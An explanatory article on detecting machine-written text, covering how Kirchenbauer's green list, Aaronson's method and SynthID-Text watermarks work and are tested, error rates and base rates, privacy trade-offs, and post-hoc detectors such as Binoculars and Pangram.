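# Detecting machine-generated text: watermarks, detectors, and the privacy and anonymity of writers

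## What detecting machine-written text means

Detecting machine-written text means determining whether a language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes on request, wrote some or all of a given text. Teachers and journal editors use detection to judge work submitted under a person's name. Online platforms use it to find propaganda, and publishers and AI companies use it to check whether anyone has copied their texts or models. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) traces detection tools back to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. European Union rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 require providers, the companies that run or supply the models, to make their output recognisable as artificial. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had begun marking Claude's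 text for users everywhere.

### How a model picks its words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The train was late because of the", a model might give "snow" a probability of 0.4, "strike" 0.3 and "weather" 0.2, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, compares the draw to a roll of virtual dice. In watermarking, the provider uses a secret key to bias the draw and can later check text for that bias.

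Biasing a model's choice of tokens to leave a watermark only works where the model has a real choice. Entropy measures how much choice it had at a given token, using the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each token that could come next. Four equally likely continuations give 2 bits of entropy, and a single certain one gives 0. Android Authority repeats an example from Anthropic, in which a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached "Principia" and the only accurate next word is "Mathematica". Srinivasan's examples range from a children's story, which leaves a great deal of choice, through computer code and maths homework to a recital of the Declaration of Independence, which leaves none.

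### Four different questions

"Did AI write this?" runs together four questions, and a method that settles one of them may be useless for the others.

Most readers want to know whether any model was involved, which is harder to determine than whether a particular model was. A watermark test covers only the models of the provider that placed the mark, so a negative result doesn't show whether a person or another company's model wrote the text. Srinivasan points out that someone who tries several providers' detectors and finds nothing still cannot be sure of having tried the right one.

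Knowing which model produced a text matters when somebody wants to hold a company responsible, but a positive result can mislead here too. In what researchers call spoofing, an outsider can reverse the meaning of a watermarked text by changing a few words while the watermark survives. The provider then appears to be the source of something its model never wrote.

How much of the text a model wrote is a separate question, since one flagged passage in a long report does not mean the whole report is machine-written.

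Another question is which person is behind a text. If a model generated it, this means finding whose account sent the prompt, which only the provider's records or an identifying mark can show. If a person wrote it, this means finding the author, which is the aim of stylometry, the measurement of writing style to tell authors apart. Language models have become good at stylometry. SFist (2026) reported that Claude named the journalist Kelsey Piper as the author of 125 words from an unpublished column, and that a friend who repeated the test on another computer got the same answer. Linking an anonymous text or account to a named person is called deanonymisation, and doing it by writing style requires no watermark or help from a provider.

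### Five approaches and what they need from the provider

The European Commission paid for a survey of the available methods before it settled the details of its rules. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) sorts the methods into five groups. It is the text volume of the Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026).

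- A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices, which the provider places with a secret key and finds again with the same key. The provider has to build it into the software that generates the text, and must then either run the test for other people or share the key with them.
- Structural marking puts the signal into the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that the signal stays in place when the provider publishes the model for anyone to download. The provider has to alter or retrain the model before release, and several of the tests also require access to the model.
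- Provenance metadata is signed information, attached to a file, about how someone made it. The provider has to issue and sign it, and plain pasted text cannot carry it.
- Logging means that the provider keeps its outputs and later searches them for a close match to the text in question. It requires a provider that will store what its users generate and answer queries about it.
- A post-hoc detector judges unmarked text by its wording and statistics, either with a classifier trained on labelled examples or with a second language model that measures how predictable the text is. It needs nothing from the provider, although the predictability test works best when the measuring model resembles the one that did the writing.

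Every method except post-hoc detection therefore depends on companies both leaving a trace and letting others look for it. They have been slower to do the second. When Puccetti wrote, none of the major providers offered the public an easy way to check a text against its models. Anthropic now has a detector, but only some business customers and eligible organisations, such as regulators, media, researchers and educational institutions, can use it. In December 2026, Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations*, quoted the former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson as "disappointed" that the public still had no effective tools. In practice, ordinary readers, and teachers whose schools have no such access, rely on post-hoc detectors.

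### Rates of error

A statistical detector gives each text a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. The true-positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. As Geng and Poibeau note, a detector that is 85% accurate is wrong 15% of the time, and the accuracy figure does not show how many of those errors are accusations against innocent people.

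Neither rate gives what an accuser most needs to know, which is how likely a flagged text is to be machine-written. That also depends on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among all the texts tested. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays, of which a model wrote 100. With a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 90 of the machine-written essays and 9 of the 900 human ones, so one flag in eleven is false. Now suppose a model wrote only 10 of the 1,000. The same detector catches 9 of them and flags about 10 of the 990 human essays, and more than half of the accused students are innocent. In general, with base rate b, the share of flags that are correct is

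(TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)).

Researchers commonly report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Puccetti adds that a provider with heavy traffic may want fewer than one false alarm in a million. Srinivasan doubts that 1% is low enough for spam filtering or for schools.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the detector is used for. In education, it can lead to a misconduct case against a student who did the work. Geng and Poibeau list unjust outcomes, damaged reputations and distrust of the institution among the consequences. Some detectors also flag non-native writers of English more often than native writers. In the search for propaganda, a platform may hide real people's posts or label them as fake. A platform that screened ten million human posts at a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. In disputes over intellectual property,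 an author may lose a contract or have to defend their claim to a book they wrote. A developer may be accused of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, when it had only gathered web pages that already contained a rival's watermarked text.

### Where "machine-generated" begins

All these rates assume that each text belongs to one of two classes. That is true of test collections, because researchers build them that way, but not of much of what people write at work and at school. Geng and Poibeau found no consistent definition of machine-generated text in the research literature. In one survey they cite, Crothers and colleagues include any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would cover a letter that had been through a spellchecker. Detectors have been trained on a much narrower range of text, mostly the output of short, direct prompts.

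Three cases show the difficulty. In the simplest, someone types "write 600 words on the causes of the First World War" and hands in the result. The model chose nearly every word, so everybody would call the text machine-generated.

In another, a person writes a full draft and asks a model to rewrite it. The argument and facts are the person's, but much of the wording, and perhaps the order, is the model's. A watermark test or post-hoc detector examines wording, so it may well classify this text the same way as the essay written from a prompt. Whether that is fair depends on what the reader cared about, since someone grading English composition has been deceived, but a scientist who wanted to know whether the experiment took place has not. Puccetti similarly distinguishes having a model polish an essay from having it write one, and knew of no method that investigated the difference directly.

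The remaining case is a human draft in which the model only corrects the grammar. For legal purposes, the European Commission's guidelines (2026) exempt grammar correction and light polishing, but require a mark on rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. Software does not match this distinction exactly. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that Claude's watermark also flags text that the model has merely proofread, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that a release they had drafted themselves could carry an AI signature. According to Android Authority, Anthropic answered that the watermark in proofread text is only in the corrections. Both claims can be true, since a dozen changed commas leave very little for a test to find, while the signal ought to grow with the number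 of words the model replaces, and nobody has fixed the point at which correction turns into rewriting.

Translation is even harder to classify. The Commission's guidelines exempt it, along with spellchecking, because the meaning stays the same. But a model that translates an article generates all the wording of the new version. A researcher who writes in Portuguese and uses a model to publish in English may not have typed any of the final text, despite having done all the intellectual work.

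Some researchers have responded by giving up the yes-or-no question. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI-generated. *MixDetect* (2026) tries to locate the machine's edits word by word, because a single label for a whole document cannot show which parts the model touched. Both approaches better reflect how people work, but they do not make detection easier. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) follows human texts through successive stages of AI editing and tests detectors at each stage. Texts from the middle stages could be harder to classify than either the untouched originals or the heavily edited final versions, so detectors may be weakest on the kind of text that honest people are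 most likely to disagree about.

Human writing is changing too, because people who read a lot of model output pick up its vocabulary. Geng and Poibeau cite studies that find traces of this vocabulary even in speech. They expect human and machine writing to grow more similar without ever becoming identical.

### Tracing misuse and exposing lawful users

Tracing that works better against misuse can also reveal more about people who have done nothing wrong. An investigator trying to break up a propaganda network would find it far more useful to know which account requested the posts than to know that a model wrote them. Any system that can identify the propagandist's account can also identify the account of a whistleblower or someone asking about an illness.

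How much a method can reveal about a writer depends on its design. A zero-bit watermark shows only that it is present. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, which may be harmless, such as a model version, or revealing, such as an account number. Puccetti describes research that combines such marks with logs to attribute a text to a particular user. Logs can hold user names and times alongside the text itself. Metadata can also identify a person. The sample record in Puccetti's study has one field for the company whose model wrote the text and another for the author's e-mail address. Providers can decline to collect any of this. Anthropic states that its watermark carries no identifying information and that nobody can trace it to a person, an organisation or a chat. Under the Commission's guidelines, the legal duty likewise focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the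 content".

A determined propagandist can pick a model that leaves no watermark, as Srinivasan observes, while the ordinary user of a commercial chatbot has no reason to. This imbalance in whose text gets marked matters less if the mark identifies nobody. Even so, Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) reported that many people were upset when Anthropic explained how its watermark works, although Google appeared to have been doing something similar with Gemini's output already.

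Checking a text also exposes it to whoever operates the test. Srinivasan would forbid detection services from storing or selling what they receive, and the Commission's guidelines call for deleting personal data as soon as detection is complete. Local differential privacy is a stricter safeguard that mathematically limits how much any single text or answer can reveal about the person behind it. It protects people even from the operator, but makes the results somewhat less precise.

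## Embedding a watermark and testing for it

The watermarks in Gemini and Claude take effect when the software draws the next token. The model computes its probabilities as usual. The software then feeds the secret key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function, whose results look random to anyone without the key but are always the same for the same inputs. Those results influence which token comes next. To test a text later, someone with the key recalculates the results from its words and checks whether the text fits them better than chance would allow. The test needs neither the prompt nor the model, so it takes very little computation.

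Designs differ in how the pseudorandom results influence the draw. The green list, which is the easiest design to understand, changes the model's probabilities, while Aaronson's method and the usual form of Google's SynthID-Text do not.

### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) begins with a crude version of a watermark. Before drawing each token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into two equal halves, green and red. The software then draws only from the green half. A person who doesn't know the lists will pick red tokens about half the time, so the chance of their writing T tokens without a red one is 1/2ᵀ, or less than one in 65,000 for 16 tokens. This method works badly when the model has no good alternative to a red token. For example, "Obama" nearly always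 follows "Barack", but the model cannot write "Obama" if it is on the red list.

Their improved version favours green tokens without banning red ones. A model's raw output is a score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The watermark first adds a constant, δ, to every green logit. The new probability of a green token k is

p̂ₖ = exp(lₖ + δ) / [Σ(red) exp(lᵢ) + Σ(green) exp(lᵢ + δ)],

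and a red token has the same formula with exp(lₖ) on top. In effect, each green token's probability grows by a factor of e^δ, and then all the probabilities shrink in proportion until they add up to 1.

In the late train example, the model gave "snow" a probability of 0.4, "strike" 0.3 and "weather" 0.2. If δ is 2, the factor is about 7.4. If "strike" is green, along with half of the remaining 0.1 of probability, "strike" rises from 0.3 to 0.69 and "snow" falls from 0.4 to 0.12. The watermark has much less effect when only one token is likely. If the model gives a single token 0.99 and that token is red, it still has a probability of at least 0.93 after the change.

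*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up paper, describes the scheme by four settings: δ, the share γ of the vocabulary that is green, the function that generates the lists, and the number of preceding tokens the function uses. Using more preceding tokens makes the lists harder for outsiders to work out, but changing a single word then alters the lists for several tokens after it.

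### Counting green tokens

The tester rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it. If G of T tokens are green, then

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green-token count exceeds the average for unmarked text. With half the vocabulary green, an unmarked 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If a text contains 125, z is 25/7.07, or 3.54, and about 2 in 10,000 unmarked texts would score that high (p ≈ 0.0002).

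A 48-token text with the same share of green tokens, 62.5%, has 30 of them, where 24 would be expected by chance. Its z is only 1.73, and about one in 24 unmarked texts would score at least that high. If the share of green tokens stays the same, z grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text needs 256 tokens to reach z = 4.

Whether 125 out of 200 counts as a detection depends on the threshold. The text passes at a z of about 2.33, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%. It fails at the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues set, which corresponds to a rate of about 3 in 100,000. The p-value is not the probability that a person wrote the text, since that also depends on the base rate.

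If someone writes "Barack Obama" thirty times and "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a naive test counts the same coincidence thirty times, so the tester should count each repeated pair once. Mixing watermarked text with other writing also weakens the evidence of a watermark. Suppose a student pastes 200 watermarked tokens, 160 of them green, into an essay with 800 tokens of their own. The pasted passage alone has a z of 8.5, but the whole essay has a z of only about 3.8. Testing each passage separately would find the pasted text, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. So does checking a text against several providers' keys. Twenty independent tests at a 1% false-positive rate would produce at least one false alarm for about 18% of unmarked texts, unless the tester raises the threshold.

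In their main experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of roughly 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, from prompts taken from news-like web pages. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, the passages averaged about 160 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4% of them at z = 4 without flagging any of the human texts. With δ = 1, it detected 76.7%. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect, but it also changes the model's word choices more.

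### Aaronson's method

Scott Aaronson had found a way round that trade-off in 2022, while on leave at OpenAI. Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, proposed leaving the model's probabilities as they are and replacing only the random numbers that decide the draw. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, he gave the exact rule. For every candidate token i, the pseudorandom function produces a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token probability pᵢ, the software picks the token with the largest value of

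rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose the numbers for "snow", "strike" and "weather" are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. Raised to the powers 1/0.4, 1/0.3 and 1/0.2, they become 0.18, 0.48 and 0.08, so "strike" wins unless a rarer word scores higher. An unlikely word has a large exponent, so it can win only if its number is very close to 1.

The rule chooses each token with exactly the probability pᵢ that the model assigned to it. To anyone without the key, rᵢ looks like a uniform random number, so −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate pᵢ. Picking the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) selects the event that happens first. The rates add up to 1, so event i comes first with probability pᵢ.

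The tester doesn't know the prompt, so doesn't know the probabilities, but can recalculate r for every token. The score is the sum of ln(1/(1 − r)) over the tokens in the text. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, and watermarked text averages more because the rule tends to select tokens with a high r. In the example, "strike" adds ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6.

Aaronson also proved how much text the test needs. The number of tokens grows in proportion to

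(1/h²) × log(1/α),

where h is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the length required, while cutting the chance of error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it. An OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

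Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text also draws from the model's own probabilities, but chooses each token by a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to seed a series of scoring functions, g₁, g₂ and so on. Each function gives every token in the vocabulary a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1. For a tournament of m rounds, the software draws 2ᵐ tokens according to the model's probabilities, allowing repeats. It pairs them at random, keeps the token in each pair with the higher g₁ score, pairs the survivors again for g₂, and continues until one token is left, breaking ties at random.

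A two-round tournament has four entrants, say "snow", "strike", "snow" and "weather". The first round pairs "snow" with "strike" and "snow" with "weather". If g₁ gives "snow" 0 and the other two words 1, "strike" and "weather" advance to the second round. If g₂ then gives "strike" 0 and "weather" 1, "weather" wins and becomes the next word in the sentence. If the preceding four words were different, the scores would be different too, and "snow" might win.

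Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion entrants, so a faster version works out the winner's probabilities directly. The basic test takes the average of all the g-values in the text,

Score = (1/mT) Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ),

where xₜ is the token at position t and rₜ is the seed there. Unmarked text should average about one half, and watermarked text more. Each round uses up some of the available entropy, so the later ones add less and less evidence.

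A match between two entrants leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. If both are the same token, that token wins, and if they differ, each has an even chance, so the winner has the same distribution as a fresh draw from the model. A match of three changes the probabilities. With two entries for "snow" and one for "strike", a fair draw would pick "snow" two times in three, but because both "snow" entries share one score, the chance falls to 7 in 12. SynthID-Text has a second configuration that deliberately uses larger matches, accepting some loss of quality for a stronger watermark.

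### What "unchanged" covers

Researchers call a scheme distortion-free, or non-distortionary, if it preserves the model's probabilities. *TTMARK* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that each token comes up exactly as often as it would without a watermark, averaged over all the keys a provider might have chosen. Aaronson's method and the two-entrant tournament meet this definition, but the green list does not.

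With one fixed key, however, the same few words always produce the same pseudorandom numbers, so a phrase that recurs within a response would influence the choice of the next token in the same way each time. SynthID-Text avoids this by not marking a token when the words before it have already appeared. Dathathri and colleagues chose a version that preserves the distribution of a single response but makes separate responses to the same prompt somewhat more alike. Someone who asks for a slogan fifty times may therefore get less variety.

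### Entropy in prose and code

Chen and colleagues prove how little a watermark can gain from a token with low entropy. In any distortion-free scheme that scores one token at a time, a token can on average add no more than

Σ √(P(x) − P(x)²)

to the evidence, where P(x) is the model's probability for each possible token x and the test then divides the total by √T. If the model is torn evenly between two words at every step, the limit is 1 per token, and a tester could hope to reach z = 4 with 16 tokens. If it is 99% sure of one word and gives the other 1%, the limit falls to 0.2, and the same confidence takes at least 400.

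Code leaves a model some freedom in its comments and variable names, but the syntax and the task fix much of the rest. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard loop that adds up a list of numbers, which a person and a machine would finish the same way after the first few tokens. The test's failures on prose had a similar cause. A sports report that the model had apparently memorised, and reproduced almost word for word, scored z = −1.13, compared with 12.73 for a passage about the Bee Gees. The test detected the watermark in every passage among the three-quarters with the most entropy.

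Results from older models are therefore a poor guide to newer ones. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choices further. Chen and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on a small Llama model released in 2024. It detected 71.8% of 200-token passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 50.3% at a rate of 0.001%. Their own method, which marks tokens in pairs to give the watermark more choices, detected 73.2% at the lower rate.

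### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google was the first to put a text watermark into a consumer product on a large scale, when it added the non-distortionary version of SynthID-Text to Gemini in 2024. Before that, it ran a live experiment on nearly 20 million responses, giving some users watermarked text and others unwatermarked text, and found no statistically significant difference in how often the two groups clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw none either. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that Google ran the experiment itself and published only aggregate results. They add that the non-distortionary design already guarantees equal quality for a single response, so the finding is to be expected.

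OpenAI had a working prototype two years before Google's release but withheld it, despite public support for detection. Willison (2024), quoting *The Wall Street Journal*, notes that a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found people worldwide in favour of a detection tool by four to one. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), updated that August, explained why the company hesitated. The watermark was highly accurate and survived local changes, but translation or rewording by another model could defeat it. OpenAI also feared that it would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Although the false-positive rate was low, testing enormous volumes of text would produce many false alarms. The company gave priority to images and audio, where it thought the risks were greater.

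OpenAI worried that a watermark test would correctly identify second-language writers who had used a model for legitimate help, and that readers would think less of them for it. This concern is different from the known bias of post-hoc detectors, which sometimes mistake plain English for machine English. A watermark test checks for a key, regardless of style.

According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began adding Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio by the end of July. On 5 October, OpenAI announced that it was extending its provenance work to text in the European Union, to comply with the AI Act. The one-line notice did not name a method, so the method may not be Aaronson's watermark.

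Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text and traces the idea to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 have carried the watermark from the start, and users cannot turn it off. It applies worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it by region. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, going back to Claude Opus 3. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes certain sampling settings.

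The company also says that short passages carry too little evidence, and that factual writing and code carry less than other text of the same length. It adds that a positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited or translated it, and that Claude may still have produced text that tests negative.

Anthropic also writes that where code has to be exact, "the watermark isn't applied". This could mean that the software switches the watermark off below some level of entropy, or that the tournament still runs but can't affect the choice because every entrant is the same token. The difference matters to anyone checking how much of Claude's output is watermarked, and Anthropic has not published a cut-off.

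### Complaints about quality, and the measurements

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, thousands of people were arguing about it online. Many said the watermark would make Claude's writing worse and was bound to damage its code. Business Insider reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions. A tool that supposedly removed the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars within a week on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

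Nobody outside Anthropic can settle the question for Claude, because doing so requires matched outputs with and without the watermark, and the company has released none. Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the published method, running the non-distortionary version of Google's open-source SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times, once with a watermark, once without one but with the same random seed, and once without one and with a new seed. The third answer showed how much a model's answers differ between runs even without a watermark. The researchers also gave the models 364 programming problems from two standard benchmarks and collected ten solutions to each under all three conditions.

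Before starting, they set the differences they would accept as equivalence. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, could change by no more than 5%. In blind comparisons judged by a language model, the watermarked answer had to win between 45% and 55% of the time. The share of code that passed its tests could change by no more than five percentage points.

| Measurement | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
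|---|---|---|
| Prose: change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Prose: change in perplexity with only a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Prose: win rate of watermarked answers | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Code that passes its tests, watermarked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code that passes its tests, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

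Both models stayed well within the limits for prose. The judge called most pairs a tie, and on Llama, changing the seed affected perplexity more than adding the watermark did. Watermarked answers were as close in meaning to their unwatermarked counterparts as two unwatermarked answers were to each other. These results don't support the complaint that watermarking spoils prose.

The results for code are less clear. Gemma did as well with the watermark as without it. Llama's success rate fell by 3.1 points, with no comparable change in the seed control. The margin of error around that drop excludes zero and extends slightly past the five-point limit, so the researchers could not establish equivalence for Llama.

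A drop is surprising because the method is supposed to preserve the model's probabilities. One possible explanation is that the guarantee holds only on average over keys. A particular key may favour a wrong step in some problem, so that several of the ten solutions repeat the mistake. Running the test with many keys would show whether this is right. An earlier study of green-list watermarks, which Nemecek and colleagues cite, found that code failed more often when every token was marked, and that marking only the high-entropy tokens avoided most of the extra failures. Programmers therefore had some reason to worry about their code, though the measured effect of SynthID-Text is at most small.

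Detection was the weaker part of the system. With the threshold set at a 1% false-positive rate, the test still missed 61% of the watermarked prose at 200 tokens and more than 40% at 400. The probability that a watermarked sample outscored an unmarked one was 0.55 and 0.57 for code, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for full-length prose, where 0.5 is chance. The watermark was harder to detect in code because the samples were short and had low entropy. Fewer than 1% of Gemma's solutions reached 200 tokens. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no test could have detected it in them.

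These rates are much lower than the 71.8% that Chen and colleagues measured at the same length and under a stricter threshold. The two studies used different models and different kinds of text. Nemecek and colleagues also scored passages by the plain average of the g-values. Google also supplies a trained detector, and Dathathri and colleagues found that some other scoring methods improve detection. A detection rate for SynthID-Text therefore may not hold for a different model, kind of text or scoring method.

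The test did not measure Claude or Gemini. It used two open models far smaller than the paid ones, all the prompts were in English, and a language model rather than human readers compared the quality of the text. Outsiders do not know how strongly Anthropic applies the watermark or how it has calibrated its detector. The commercial system could do better or worse than the test suggests, in both quality and detection.

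Users can check Anthropic's assurance that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens by inspecting the text character by character and comparing token counts. So far, their findings agree with the company. The promise that the watermark carries no identifying information is much harder to check. Although SynthID-Text as published is a zero-bit watermark, outsiders cannot see how a company assigns its keys.

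### Editing and forgery

Light edits leave much of the watermark's signal in place, because the score adds up evidence from many short runs of tokens and the unedited runs still count. Fully rewriting or translating the text removes most of the signal. Between these extremes, whether the test detects the watermark depends on the length of the text and the test's threshold.

Outsiders can also sometimes forge a watermark on text the model never produced. A positive test is therefore weak evidence against a provider, or a supposed user of its model, when somebody had a motive to frame them.

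Aaronson told AXRP that publishing the key would let anyone run the test, but would also make the watermark easier to remove or forge. If the key stays secret, outsiders have to take the provider's word for the result. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised the case of police who find a letter that helped terrorists and ask the company whether its model wrote it. If a yes would put the company in serious trouble, it could say no without running the test. Aaronson preferred a watermark that anyone could check with a public key but only the provider could place, though he did not then know how to build one. Researchers have since published such schemes, but the watermark that Google released still uses the same secret key for marking and testing.

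## Recognising machine text that carries no watermark

When a text has no watermark, or the provider won't run the test, a reader can judge only by the wording. Post-hoc detectors examine the wording with either a statistical test of predictability or a trained classifier. In 2026 it also became practical to ask a leading chatbot who wrote a text.

### Perplexity

To measure perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, the tester runs the text through the model and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The average surprise, or log-perplexity, is

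log PPL = −(1/L) Σ ln P(xᵢ),

where L is the number of tokens and P(xᵢ) is the probability of token i, given everything before it. Perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had been picking among ten equally likely tokens.

To keep the sum short, this example scores only the last four words of "The train was late because of the snow". A model might give "because" a probability of 0.5, "of" 0.4, "the" 0.5 and "snow" 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.92, 0.69 and 0.92, which average 0.80, so the perplexity is about 2.2. If the last word were "swans" instead, the other three scores would stay the same, but "swans" might have a probability of only 0.001, giving a negative logarithm of 6.91. The average would then rise to 2.30 and the perplexity to 10.

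Models mostly choose likely words, so their text tends to have a lower perplexity than human text, and a simple detector could flag everything below a threshold. But perplexity depends on the subject as well as the writer, and the tester doesn't know the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Scored without the prompt, the result had a higher perplexity than the average human text, so a perplexity test would have attributed it to a person.

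### Comparing two models

Hans and colleagues built a detector, Binoculars, that allows for the subject by estimating how surprising a machine's own choices would be at the same points in the text. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. At each position, both models assign a probability to every token v in the vocabulary. The detector then calculates how surprising the first model's predictions are, on average, to the second:

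log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ P₁(v) ln P₂(v).

This is the log of the cross-perplexity. The Binoculars score is

B = log PPL / log X-PPL.

The word a writer chooses at a given position affects the top of the fraction there but not the bottom, which depends only on the words before it. Suppose that after "because of the" both models give "snow" a probability of 0.4, "strike" 0.3 and "weather" 0.2, and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over a hundred other words, including "swans". The expected surprise, which is the bottom of the fraction, is 1.74. The surprise for "snow" is 0.92, about half of that, and for "swans" it is 6.91, about four times as much.

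Suppose two whole texts both have a log-perplexity of 3. One is about capybaras, and its odd subject makes every next word hard to guess, so the log cross-perplexity is 3.5 and B is 0.86. The other is a routine business letter with a log cross-perplexity of 2.5, so B is 1.2. Hans and colleagues classify texts that score below 0.901 as machine-written, so Binoculars would flag only the first text, although both have the same perplexity. The real capybara text scored 0.73, also below the threshold.

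In the original tests, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, without being trained on any of ChatGPT's output. It did better on longer texts. It also flagged three of eleven famous human texts, including the US Constitution, because those texts appear so often in training data that language models can predict almost every word.

Binoculars did much worse on later models. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, ran it at its strict setting on news and magazine-style articles. It detected 97% of the articles by GPT-4o but only 10% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI reasoning model.

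The scores of statistical detectors are also easy to misread as probabilities. *Who Writes What* (2025) gives false-positive rates for several open detectors at different thresholds. GLTR, an early tool, flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95, so someone who took a score above 0.5 to mean "more likely than not machine-written" would have misjudged nearly all of the human texts.

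### Training a classifier

Developers can train a classifier without a formula for machine style. They show a neural network many correctly labelled texts and adjust it until its answers match the labels. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, explain how they built Pangram, a commercial detector.

The developers began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, when machine text was rare, and set 4 million aside for testing. For each human document used in training, a language model wrote a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and at about the same length. If the original was a four-star review of a restaurant, for example, the prompt asked for a four-star review of that restaurant. Without this matching, the classifier might learn that machine texts are longer or cover different subjects, which would not help it classify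 new material. The developers also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".

Adding more random examples stopped helping at around 40,000 per type of text, because most of them were too easy to classify. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained classifier over the remaining human documents and added the ones it wrongly flagged to the training set, along with a machine-written mirror of each. They then retrained the classifier and repeated the process, which is called hard negative mining. By the company's own measurements, this cut the false-positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on the documents set aside, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles.

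A classifier can recognise text from some models that were absent from its training data. Emi and Spero report that Pangram caught over 99% of the output of seven such models at a 1% false-positive rate. But new models can write in ways that the classifier's training examples don't cover. Pangram (2026) acknowledged in May that its detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The company retrained it and reported a more than fourfold improvement on Claude Opus 4.7. An error rate therefore applies only to the detector version and models tested, and may be out of date within months.

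### Asking a chatbot

In May 2026, people accused a writer shortlisted for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether the accusation was true, and many people mocked the magazine for asking. The writer was not found guilty of anything, and the story won.

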